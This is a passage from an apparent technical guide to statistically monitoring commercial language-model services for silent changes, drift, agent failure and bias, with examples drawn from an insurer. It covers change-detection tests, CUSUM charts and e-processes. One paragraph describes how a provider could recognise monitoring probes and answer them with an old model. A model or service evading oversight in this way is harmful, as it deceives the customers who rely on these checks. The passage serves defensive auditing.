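Change detection tests whether the model still produces the same distribution of outputs, regardless of whether its answers are correct. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this as a two-sample test in *Model Equality Testing*. The user sends each prompt several times to both the service and a reference, then compares the two sets of texts. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date.

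Two samples of long texts will rarely contain the same text twice, so counting exact matches tells the user little. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two texts have the same token. This count is called a Hamming kernel, *k*. From it they calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = average *k* within the reference + average *k* within the current sample − 2 × average *k* between the two.

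Suppose the reference texts for one prompt are "pay in full" and "pay in part", and the current ones are "pay the claim" and "pay the rest". If each word is a token, the two reference texts match in two positions, and so do the two current ones. Each reference text matches each current text in only one position, "pay". The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If both samples came from the same distribution, texts would match as often between the samples as within them, and the MMD would be close to 0.

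To find out how large the MMD can get by chance, the user can draw many pairs of samples from the reference and calculate the MMD for each pair. Alternatively, the user can pool the two actual samples, repeatedly split the pool at random, and calculate the MMD for each split.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models with 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short Wikipedia excerpt in one of five languages. They used 50-token answers, an average of ten answers per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Some of the altered models used less precise weights, which make a model cheaper to run, and others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-made. The median power against these changes was 77.4 per cent. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. The test detected light retraining on computer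 code more than half the time, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, in the summer of 2024. All of them offered Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Because providers commonly run these models at 32-bit or 16-bit precision, the researchers flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both versions. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar. For one model, Perplexity's version was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, was. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

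Users who can run the reference model themselves can also use a test by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR* (2025). For each prompt, the test draws one answer from the service and typically 100 from the reference, then ranks the service's answer among the others using the reference model's probabilities. If the service and the reference sample from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely. *DiFR* also considers checks in which the two share a random seed, the number that determines the draws. Both should then pick the same tokens except where numerical differences change the choice, so almost no sampling noise remains.

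### Tracking log probabilities

Comparing texts takes many samples because each text is a single random draw from the model's probabilities. If the interface returns logprobs, the user can read some of those probabilities directly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a very short prompt, request one output token and record the logprobs of the likeliest tokens. Most interfaces that offer logprobs list them for between 5 and 20 tokens. Rounding makes these numbers fluctuate slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages.

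For each token *i*, let *a_i* be its average logprob in the reference requests and *b_i* its average in the current ones. With *m* different tokens, the statistic is

*S* = (|*a_1* − *b_1*| + … + |*a_m* − *b_m*|) / *m*.

If a token is missing from one request's list, the researchers give it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true logprob cannot be higher.

Suppose the insurer uses one old claim as the prompt, follows only "approve" and "refer", and makes four requests in each period:

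| Request | "approve", reference | "approve", now | "refer", reference | "refer", now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.56 | −1.20 | −1.08 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −0.58 | −1.17 | −1.11 |
| 3 | −0.49 | −0.55 | −1.22 | −1.07 |
| 4 | −0.51 | −0.57 | −1.19 | −1.10 |
| Average | −0.505 | −0.565 | −1.195 | −1.090 |

The averages differ by 0.060 for "approve" and 0.105 for "refer", so *S* is 0.0825. A permutation test shows whether chance could explain this. If the model has not changed, it makes no difference which requests came from which period. The insurer can therefore pool the eight requests, split them into two groups of four in every possible way and calculate *S* for each split. Of the 70 splits, only the original and the one with the groups swapped give an *S* as large as 0.0825, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9 per cent. With more requests there are too many splits to try, so a program tries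 a random sample of them.

In this example, the probability of "approve" has fallen from about 60 to 57 per cent. The insurer would need about 3,000 answers from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this drop from the decisions alone, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

To measure how small a change logprob tracking can detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered variants of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, 290 variants in all. They retrained some variants for 1 to 512 steps and removed weights from others or added random noise to them. They compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

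Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1:

| Method | AUC | Smallest share of removed weights that it reliably detects | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 1 in 1,024 or fewer | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 1 in 2 | $146 |

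The confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of logprob tracking is its lower cost. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt each hour. Each test in the benchmark used ten requests per prompt from each version of the model, so at this rate a new batch takes ten hours to collect. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of retraining that takes less compute than full retraining and changes the weights far less. The AUC averages over all alarm limits, so it does not give the test's power at the false alarm rate an insurer might choose.

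The researchers then sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. They compared each block of 24 requests with the 24 before it. They counted a suspected change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three of these changes affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

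Nobody knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. The researchers asked some providers about earlier ones. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those that declined, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The limit of 12 standard deviations is a rule of thumb, and the study could not measure its false alarm rate.

The other limit makes the field study much less sensitive than the benchmark. An *S* of 1.0 means that token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, whereas *S* is 0.08 in the insurer's example. The study could also miss a gradual change, because the reference moves forward every hour. It is good evidence that large, sudden changes happen in commercial services, but it doesn't show how often smaller ones do.

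### Detecting changes from tokens alone

Most services do not return logprobs. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from the text alone by choosing prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have almost equal probabilities. They call these prompts border inputs.

The method works because a low temperature magnifies small differences. The model gives each token a score before applying the temperature. If the scores of the top two differ by *d*, the odds between them are e^(*d*/*T*) to 1. When the scores are tied, each token comes up half the time at any temperature above 0. Suppose a small change to the model moves the scores apart by 0.05. At *T* = 1 the leading token comes up 51 per cent of the time, and a user would need thousands of answers to notice. At *T* = 0.01 it comes up 99 per cent of the time.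 If one token was already well ahead, the same change would make no visible difference, because that token would still come up almost every time.

Border inputs turn out to be easy to find:

1. Send many short random prompts three times each at temperature 0.
2. Keep the prompts that do not always give the same answer.
3. Send each of these 50 times to record a reference.
4. Later, send them again a few times and compare the answers.

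The simplest test raises an alarm if a token appears in the old answers but not the new ones, or the reverse. With one prompt, two equally likely tokens and three new answers, this gives too many false alarms, because a sound model returns the same token all three times in a quarter of cases. Ten new answers would reduce this to 0.2 per cent. The researchers instead use five prompts with three new answers each, and average the differences between the tokens' shares of the old and new answers.

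On altered versions of nine open models, this gave an AUC of about 0.9 for $2.20 a year. At the same cost, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 reached 0.61. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. This is better evidence than the logprob study has for any of its 37 suspected changes, but it covers only one of the eight changes found here.

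The method also depends on rounding. Exact ties should almost never occur, and the researchers attribute the ones they found to limited numerical precision and the varying batches described by Thinking Machines Lab. If a provider switched to batch-invariant inference on uniform hardware, every prompt would always give the same token at temperature 0, and border inputs would disappear. The insurer could then go back to exact known-answer tests.

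### From a detected change to a fault

A change is not necessarily a fault, since the provider may have replaced its processors or improved the model. In one suspected change in the logprob study, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that converts between text and tokens. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD with differences in accuracy on a set of programming problems and found that it accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in these differences, partly because two models can be equally bad in different ways.

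If the prompt "x" raises an alarm, the insurer should therefore look more closely at how the model handles claims. It can send the forty old claims several times each, repeat the metamorphic tests and have handlers read a larger sample of approvals. The test on "x" needs fewer resources than these checks, so the insurer can run it every hour and the others only after an alarm, although hourly testing brings back the problem of accumulating false alarms.

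A test of the first token can also miss changes that appear later in the answer. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times without changing how they begin. And if the model was already approving bad invoices when the insurer recorded the reference, all of these change tests will pass as long as it keeps approving them. The insurer therefore has to compare the model's decisions from the reference period with handlers' decisions before relying on the reference.

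A self-test is also limited by what the provider's interface allows. Chauvin and colleagues asked for logprobs at 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and received them from 164, or 23 per cent. A provider can also make the test more expensive after a customer already depends on it. On 24 September 2025, requests to the GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter began to fail unless they allowed at least 16 tokens of output, although OpenAI's own interface still accepted one-token requests.

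A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the probes and answer them with the old model or from stored results. A lone "x" that arrives every hour is easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider caught doing this would suffer more than one that made an undisclosed update, but that deters only providers who expect to be caught. The insurer can make the probes harder to recognise by using old claims as prompts, changing them from time to time and sending them at irregular intervals among real claims. Longer prompts cost more, but a thousand tokens an hour comes to only about $26 a year at the GPT-4.1 prices in the study. Disguising the probes helps against a provider that filters requests, though the model may still respond differently to inputs that look like tests.

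## Testing continuously without too many false alarms

A test that runs every hour runs 8,760 times a year. If its false alarm rate is 5 per cent, a sound model will set off about 438 false alarms a year, more than one a day.

The simplest remedy is to make each test stricter. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5 per cent, the insurer can divide 5 per cent by the year's 8,760 hourly tests and use a false alarm rate of about 0.0006 per cent per test. Suppose it counts the referrals among 50 claims every hour, and a sound model refers 10 per cent. The alarm limit then rises from 10 referrals to 17. If the referral rate doubles, each test has a 1.4 per cent chance of detecting it, down from 56 per cent, so the insurer waits almost three days on average for an alarm. The delay is long because each test uses only the latest hour's claims.

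### Stopping at the first small p-value

If the insurer instead adds each hour's claims to one growing sample and recalculates the p-value each time, it will raise too many false alarms. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the insurer calculates it once, at a time chosen in advance. At the 5 per cent level, the alarm goes off when the count is about two standard deviations from its expected value. Even a sound model's count fluctuates, and if the insurer keeps checking, the count will eventually be that far off. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of a false alarm is about 19 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the number of checks grows. Collecting another batch because the p-value came out at 6 per cent also raises the chance of a false alarm, though by less.

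Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a trap for anyone who monitors a stream with no fixed end. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured its effect on systems in which one language model judges another's answers and the judge may also change. The rolling z-test, which the paper describes as the industry default, repeatedly checks whether recent scores have moved away from the reference. It raised false alarms on 75 per cent of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67 per cent in another.

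### CUSUM charts

Factories faced the same problem before AI. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up evidence from one item to the next. For each output, it needs the probability of seeing that output if the component is sound and the probability if the component has the fault the operator fears.

Suppose the claims model must cite a policy clause with every decision, and the insurer's software checks that the clause exists. The insurer tolerates a failure rate of 1 per cent and fears a rate of 3 per cent. The chart starts at *S_0* = 0, and after each output

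*S_t* = max(0, *S_(t−1)* + *L_t*),

where *L_t* is the logarithm of the output's probability under the feared rate divided by its probability under the tolerated one. A failure adds ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.10. A pass adds ln(0.97/0.99), which is −0.02. The alarm goes off when *S_t* reaches a limit *h*. With *h* = 6.9, for example, seven failures within 45 outputs are enough.

Because the score never falls below zero, a long good period does not build up credit that later failures would have to use up first. The choice of *h* determines how the chart trades slower detection for fewer false alarms. For this example the approximate averages are:

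| Alarm limit *h* | Outputs until a false alarm, at a 1% failure rate | Outputs until detection, at a 3% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 16,000 | 300 |
| 6.9 | 160,000 | 480 |
| 9.2 | 1,600,000 | 650 |

With each row down the table, false alarms become ten times rarer and detection takes only about 175 more outputs. At a thousand claims a day, the settings in the middle row give one false alarm in about five months and detection within half a day.

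Statisticians call the average time to a false alarm the average run length, and its unit matters. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies a learned CUSUM to the tokens of a single answer to find where a language model starts making things up. It treats a run length of 100 tokens as the standard equivalent of a 1 per cent false alarm rate. At that setting, a monitor that restarts after each alarm would raise about five false alarms in an accurate 500-token answer.

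False alarms can also come early even when the average run length is long. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) gives the example of an alarm that is equally likely to go off at any step up to some maximum. If the maximum is 2,000 outputs, the average run length is about 1,000, but a tenth of the false alarms come within the first 200. A CUSUM chart will always raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

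### Betting against the hypothesis that all is well

An e-process can limit the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each output before seeing it. If the component is sound, no allowed bet favors the gambler. The gambler therefore can't expect to gain money unless something is wrong, so the money measures the evidence against the component.

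Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, states that if all is well, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches *c* units is at most 1/*c*. To see why, suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 1,000 units. No stopping rule turns a fair game into a favourable one, so the gambler's expected money is still at most 1. If the chance of reaching 1,000 is *q*, the expected money is at least 1,000 × *q*, so *q* is at most one in a thousand.

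For the cited clauses, the insurer can multiply the evidence by 0.03/0.01 = 3 after each failure and by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, after each pass. At the tolerated rate of 1 per cent the average multiplier is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1,

so the bet is fair. At any lower rate the gambler loses on average. If 3 of the first 100 outputs fail, the evidence stands at about 3.7, and if only one fails, at about 0.4. The insurer can look after every output and stop whenever it likes. If it sounds the alarm at 1,000, the chance that a sound model ever sets it off is at most 0.1 per cent.

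At the feared rate, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.0132

per output. The alarm needs ln 1,000 = 6.91, so detection takes about 6.91/0.0132, or 525 outputs. The true average is slightly higher, because the last failure usually carries the evidence past 1,000.

Detection takes about 195 outputs if the actual rate is 5 per cent, and about 3,500 if it is 2 per cent. Below about 1.8 per cent the evidence shrinks on average, so the alarm will probably never go off, even if the model is worse than the insurer tolerates. An insurer that cares about such small excesses has to bet on a lower feared rate, or split the initial money among bets on several rates.

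An e-process of this kind raised false alarms 4.2 per cent of the time in a 500-step simulation with aggressive stopping in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026). *Who Drifted* also compared its e-process with the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, after calibrating that test on unchanged data. The Page–Hinkley test's false-alarm rates were 8 and 3 per cent on the two datasets, but when the judge became slightly more lenient, it detected the change in only 8 per cent of runs on one dataset and 40 per cent on the other. The e-process needed no calibration data and detected all the changes, as far as its limited supply of test items allowed.

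The 0.1 per cent limit requires each output's chance of failure, given everything that came before, to be at most 1 per cent. The outputs need not be independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, explains that failures may cluster in deployed language models because users react to earlier answers, and retrieved documents and tools change what the model sees next. Suppose the model fails on 3 per cent of storm claims but on almost no others. In a stormy week the evidence may then reach 1,000, even though the failure rate for the year is below 1 per cent.

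An operator who expects such variation can widen the hypothesis. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) allows only bets that do not gain money on average under any probability in a tolerated range. In its example, an agent that tries to step right should succeed between 65 and 85 per cent of the time. A bet that multiplies the money by 1.1 after a success and 0.4 after a failure is allowed, because even at 85 per cent its average multiplier is only 0.995. If wind raises the success rate to 95 per cent, the average becomes 1.065 and the evidence tends to grow. In tests on 925 cases across 23 simulated environments, the new design usually detected a mismatch sooner than earlier ones. The drawback of a wide range is that the monitor ignores every change that stays inside it.

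CUSUM fits the same picture if a new gambler with 1 unit joins at every output. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe CUSUM as following the richest of these gamblers. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure follows their total money *M*, which it updates by

*M_t* = (1 + *M_(t−1)*) × (the multiplier for output *t*).

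New money keeps arriving, so Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of ever reaching 1,000. The average run length is still guaranteed to be at least 1,000 outputs, and in practice it can be far longer, as the table for CUSUM shows.

### Conformal test martingales

The clause example works because the insurer can name a tolerated failure rate. Often it has only a collection of past cases that went well. A conformal test martingale turns such a collection into an e-process. ("Martingale" is the mathematical name for a gambler's money in a fair game.)

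Suppose another model predicts repair costs, and the insurer later sees the actual bills. The strangeness score for each car is the difference between the bill and the prediction. The monitor ranks each new score among the old ones, and the p-value is roughly the share of scores at least as large. If the new score is the fifth largest of 100, the p-value is about 0.05. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

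The gambler bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. One such bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − *p*, so a p-value of 0.05 gives 1.45 and a p-value of 0.9 gives 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread, the multiplier averages exactly 1. If the predictions get worse, small p-values become common and the money grows. Ville's inequality limits false alarms as before, without any assumption about how repair costs are distributed. It does assume exchangeability, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely, so nothing changes over time.

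This assumption makes the alarm too sensitive for many purposes, because even a harmless change violates it. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hospital using the model doesn't need an alarm if it starts to receive more young adults, who are at low risk and well represented in the training data. But it should find out quickly if it receives far older patients than the model was trained on, or if a new microbe is especially severe in children.

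### How WATCH separates harmless shifts from harmful ones

WATCH runs two martingales side by side. The main one bets on the model's errors, and the other looks only at the inputs.

1. At first, the main martingale ranks new errors among the old ones in the usual way.
2. When the inputs martingale passes a limit, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The classifier's answers show how much more common each kind of input has become.
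3. WATCH then gives the old cases weights, so that their mix resembles the new mix, and ranks new errors against the weighted cases.
4. If the change in the mix explains the new errors, the p-values are evenly spread again and the main martingale stays low. Otherwise it grows and sets off the alarm.

If both martingales have reacted, WATCH attributes the alarm to inputs too unfamiliar to adjust for. If only the main martingale has reacted, the likely cause is concept drift.

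Prinster and colleagues tested a harmless shift on US survey data about medical spending. The model predicted ranges that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The mix of people changed after the 500th of 3,000 test cases, but the ranges still contained the true value at least that often. A standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, and WATCH did not. In a second test, they brightened photographs. When the brightening was slight and more than half the photographs were untouched, only the standard martingale raised an alarm. WATCH first raised an alarm at the strongest brightening, with 30 per cent of the photographs untouched.

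For harmful shifts, they measured how many cases each method needed after concept drift began, averaged over 200 runs. The rival methods track how often the ranges miss the true value:

| Data | WATCH, at most 1% chance of ever a false alarm | Rival, same limit | WATCH with Shiryaev–Roberts, run length 20,000 | Rival, same run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
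| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the stricter guarantee, WATCH detected the drift more than three times as fast. Under the weaker one, it was much faster only for superconductors. A standard martingale detected the drift about as quickly as WATCH in every case, so the weighting reduces needless alarms while barely slowing detection.

The models in these tests were small neural networks, and the paper leaves language models and agents to future work. Its first four versions omitted an assumption that a central theorem needs. The fifth adds the assumption, which holds in the setting of the experiments. For the insurer, the main practical difficulty is that WATCH needs the actual repair bills to calculate the errors.

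WATCH adapts the monitor while the model stays fixed. A model that keeps adjusting itself to its inputs is much harder to monitor. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) ran CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts detectors on recordings of 405 runs of such models with clean data. Both detectors raised false alarms in every run, even with the limit at 100,000. The models' adjustments had changed the scores, so the assumption behind the guarantee was false, and no choice of limit could have restored the guarantee.

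### Faults that begin late

E-processes are slow to detect a failure that begins after a long sound period, a weakness that short experiments don't reveal. While the model is sound, the evidence in the clause example shrinks by about 0.9 per cent per output. After 10,000 sound outputs, it is around 10^−40. If the failure rate then rises to 3 per cent, the evidence must first grow back to its starting value, and detection takes about 7,500 outputs instead of 525.

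*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, October 2026) describes a method that avoids most of this loss. It divides the initial unit among gamblers who start at different times and hold their shares in cash until then. Unlike CUSUM, this adds no new money, so Ville's inequality still applies. The gambler who starts at output 10,001 gets a little under one millionth of a unit. In the clause example, that gambler needs about 1,600 outputs to bring the total to 1,000, so the delay in detecting a fault that begins late is about three times the original instead of fourteen times.

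The researchers tested the method on photographs that suddenly became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones. With 1,000 reference photographs, the median detection delay was 51 photographs, compared with 245 for an earlier conformal method. They also prove that any monitor that limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm must require stronger evidence as time passes, and that its delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the fault. CUSUM's delay does not grow like this because its guarantee is weaker. An insurer that can tolerate a false alarm every few months may therefore prefer CUSUM, while an e-process suits an alarm that triggers an expensive shutdown.

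### Monitoring text when nobody knows what will change

All these methods need a number for each output. For written explanations, the insurer would have to decide in advance whether to measure length, tone or something else, and the next change might not affect whatever it chose. Zhou and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, let the monitor choose as it goes. Before each new text, the monitor uses the earlier ones to predict what may have changed and bets on that prediction. The result of the bet depends on how the new text compares with a set of reference texts. Because the monitor places each bet before seeing the new text, it can change what it looks for at any time without making the game unfair.

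One version uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned ambiance from 52 to 88 per cent. The monitor found the right question by itself and detected the change faster than every monitor with a fixed measure, except one that the researchers had given the true difference between the old and new reviews.

The researchers also tested the method at the University of California, San Francisco, on notes that an AI scribe drafts for doctors. In notes from the 60 days before and after an update in the rheumatology department, the adaptive monitors detected the change sooner than the fixed ones. After the update, doctors less often had to restructure the drafts or remove redundant text, so the monitors had detected an improvement. The test replayed past notes, and the researchers already knew the date of the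 update. The false alarm guarantee is also approximate, because it strictly holds only as the reference set becomes very large, although 30 texts were enough in their experiments.

### Stopping an agent partway through a task

An agent can fail at a task even if the agent itself hasn't changed. Suppose the insurer's agent gathers documents, compares them with the policy and drafts a decision, and a second model scores the work after each step. The insurer wants to stop a run early if it is bound to fail, but each extra check of the scores adds to the risk of stopping a run that would have succeeded.

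*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) treats "this run will succeed" as the hypothesis that all is well. It uses past runs with known results to train a simple classifier for each step. The classifier estimates how much more likely the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one, and this ratio is the evidence against the hypothesis. If the ratios were exact, Ville's inequality would give the alarm limit. Because they are estimates, *E-valuator* takes the highest evidence that each successful past run reached and sets a limit that few successful runs would exceed. For a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, the paper's settings require at least 49 successful runs, and a few hundred past runs in total gave good results.

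They tested the method on six sets of mathematical problems and other questions, with three agents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they allowed a false alarm rate of 40 per cent:

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Scores alone, stopped below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Scores alone, with a calibrated limit | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

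E-valuator kept false alarms within the guaranteed rate and still caught most failures, but it stopped three in ten good runs, which few businesses would accept. On a set of mathematical problems it cut token use by 16 per cent, but the share of correct answers fell from 57 to 49 per cent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong or missing answer does. The guarantee also holds only while new runs resemble past ones, so the insurer has to recalibrate the limit whenever the agent changes.

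### When the right answers come late or never

The insurer learns at once whether a cited clause exists, but it may not learn for months, if ever, that it approved a bad claim. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the interval between a decision and its outcome the blind period. It usually lasts days or weeks in card fraud and can last years in medicine.

An e-process remains valid when answers arrive late, and the insurer can update it as each one comes in. The delay adds to the detection time. But the test becomes unreliable if the insurer counts bad outcomes sooner than good ones. If customers report errors within a week and the insurer counts silence as a pass only after three months, the first answers will contain too many failures, and the evidence against the model will grow even if the model is sound. The insurer should therefore wait three months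 before counting each claim, whatever its outcome.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows that a monitor can miss a decline in performance if the correct answers arrive late. It simulated a mental-health classifier that slowly got worse. The monitor raised an alarm if precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, fell by more than 5 per cent. When the correct answers arrived immediately, the monitor raised the alarm soon after the decline began. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

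Proxy signals, such as shifts in the inputs or in the model's confidence, are available immediately, but they did not help in this case. One measure of input drift across 22 features gave occasional alerts from the start, but these were unrelated to the size of the problem. Tests on the three most important features found nothing.

Solozobov's experiment shows more precisely when proxies work. He added artificial drift to a public set of about 590,000 card transactions and withheld the true labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of proxies detected every shift that changed the inputs, but never detected concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Fraudsters try to cause this kind of drift by making their transactions look like ordinary ones. The perfect score on input shifts probably overstates how well proxies work, because this is one experiment by a single independent researcher who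 designed the drift himself. The failure on concept drift does not depend on his design, because no method that uses only inputs could detect drift that leaves them unchanged.

Under concept drift, accuracy estimates based on the model's own confidence are usually too high, which can be worse than having no estimate. A proxy that raises no alarm is therefore weak evidence that the decisions are still right.

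In a recession more borrowers default, but a credit model may still rank them correctly, so a rise in defaults alone doesn't show that the model has failed. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) takes the number of defaults in each month as given and tests only whether they fall on the loans the model scored as risky. Its monitor therefore ignores a general rise in defaults and reacts when the model's scores no longer separate good loans from bad ones as they should.

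The insurer can also combine a few true answers with many estimated ones. Suppose a second model checks 10,000 approvals and marks 3 per cent as wrong. Handlers recheck a random 500 of the 10,000 and find 20 errors (4 per cent), where the second model had marked 14 (2.8 per cent). The second model's figure was 1.2 percentage points too low on this sample, so the insurer adds 1.2 points to the original 3 per cent and gets a corrected estimate of 4.2 per cent for all 10,000. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) build a continuous monitor on this idea in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. The monitor raises an alarm only when the lowest plausible error rate exceeds the original error rate by more than a tolerated margin. A poor second model makes the monitor slower to raise an alarm but does not cause extra false alarms, because the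 handlers' answers correct its mistakes.

Without such help, how quickly the insurer detects a problem depends on how many approvals the handlers recheck each day. If the insurer tolerates 1 per cent of approvals being wrong and wants to detect a rate of 3 per cent, the e-process above needs about 525 rechecked approvals. At ten a day that takes more than seven weeks, during which the model may decide about 50,000 claims. At fifty a day it takes eleven days.

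## How many outputs it takes to find a small bias or a rare failure

An insurer can detect a threefold rise in wrong approvals by rechecking about 525 claims. Finding a small bias or ruling out a rare failure usually takes far more. The insurer can calculate how many before it starts, and sometimes it will find that the test is not worth running.

### Comparing two groups

Take theft claims, and say the model approves 52 per cent of those from district A and 50 per cent of those from district B. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent, the number of claims needed from each district is

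*n* = 7.85 × [*p_1*(1 − *p_1*) + *p_2*(1 − *p_2*)] / (*p_1* − *p_2*)²,

where *p_1* and *p_2* are the two approval rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The alarm goes off when the observed gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, a standard error being the typical size of the chance variation in the gap. For that to happen 80 per cent of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger.

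Here *n* is 7.85 × 0.4996/0.0004, or about 9,800 claims from each district. With 20 theft claims a day from each, the insurer would need 16 months to collect them. Since the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap to one point quadruples the number to about 39,000. A gap of ten points, between 50 and 60 per cent, requires about 385 claims from each district.

Even a clear gap in live traffic may have an innocent cause. For instance, claimants in district B might send in fewer receipts, so a fair model would approve fewer of their claims.

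### What paired prompts save

Sending each old claim twice, with only the address changed, removes that explanation and also needs far fewer claims. The number of pairs is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × (share of pairs in which the decisions differ) / (gap)².

If 4 per cent of pairs disagree and the gap is 2 points, then 3 per cent of pairs favour district A and 1 per cent favour district B. The formula gives 785 pairs, and a slightly more exact version gives about 780, or about 1,560 requests instead of 19,600. Pairing needs fewer requests because most of the variation in the model's decisions comes from differences between claims, and these cancel out within a pair.

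Randomness in the answers reduces the saving, because it makes some pairs disagree by chance. If 20 per cent of pairs disagree, detecting the same gap takes about 3,900 pairs. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) audits models that judge how urgently patients need care, and for this reason it always has the model pick its most likely token.

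The two versions must also differ in nothing else. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that paired benchmarks rest on the assumption that the changed attribute caused every difference in the output. The triage audit compares a plain case description with the same description plus a phrase about, say, the patient's housing. A model might react to any extra phrase, so an auditor should also test a clearly irrelevant one, such as a mention of a hobby.

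### Subgroups, averages and wording

Equal average approval rates can hide a bias against a subgroup. For example, the model might approve 90 per cent of men's claims at every age, 94 per cent of claims from women under 60 and 86 per cent of claims from older women. If half the women are in each age group, both sexes have an approval rate of 90 per cent, and a test that compares all men with all women will not detect the bias. Detecting the four-point gap among older claimants takes a sample of about 1,030 older women and as many older men.

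The insurer doesn't know in advance which subgroup to examine. If it runs independent tests on 20 subgroups, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent by 20 brings that chance below 5 per cent, but each comparison then needs 1.9 times as many cases. To detect the gap between 50 and 52 per cent, the insurer would need about 18,700 claims in each group, or about 750,000 in total. With pairs, it would need about 1,500 per subgroup, or 30,000 in total, which it can send to a model in a few days.

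Suppose an insurer tests 20 subgroups with only 1,000 live claims in each. Each test has a 15 per cent chance of detecting the two-point gap, if there is one, and less than a 2 per cent chance after the correction for 20 tests. Finding no gap is therefore almost no evidence of fairness.

Bias can also appear in the wording when the decisions are identical. The model might approve two claims but request more receipts for only one. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) audits how the quality of a model's advice varies with the user's identity after the model has agreed to help. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that benchmarks with fixed answer choices miss failures that appear only in open-ended responses. It also found that standard reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its answers, made the answers more helpful but increased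 this kind of bias, partly because the scoring model was itself sensitive to demographic cues. To test for such bias, the insurer has to choose what to measure, such as the number of documents requested, and every extra measure adds to the number of tests.

### A paired audit of five models

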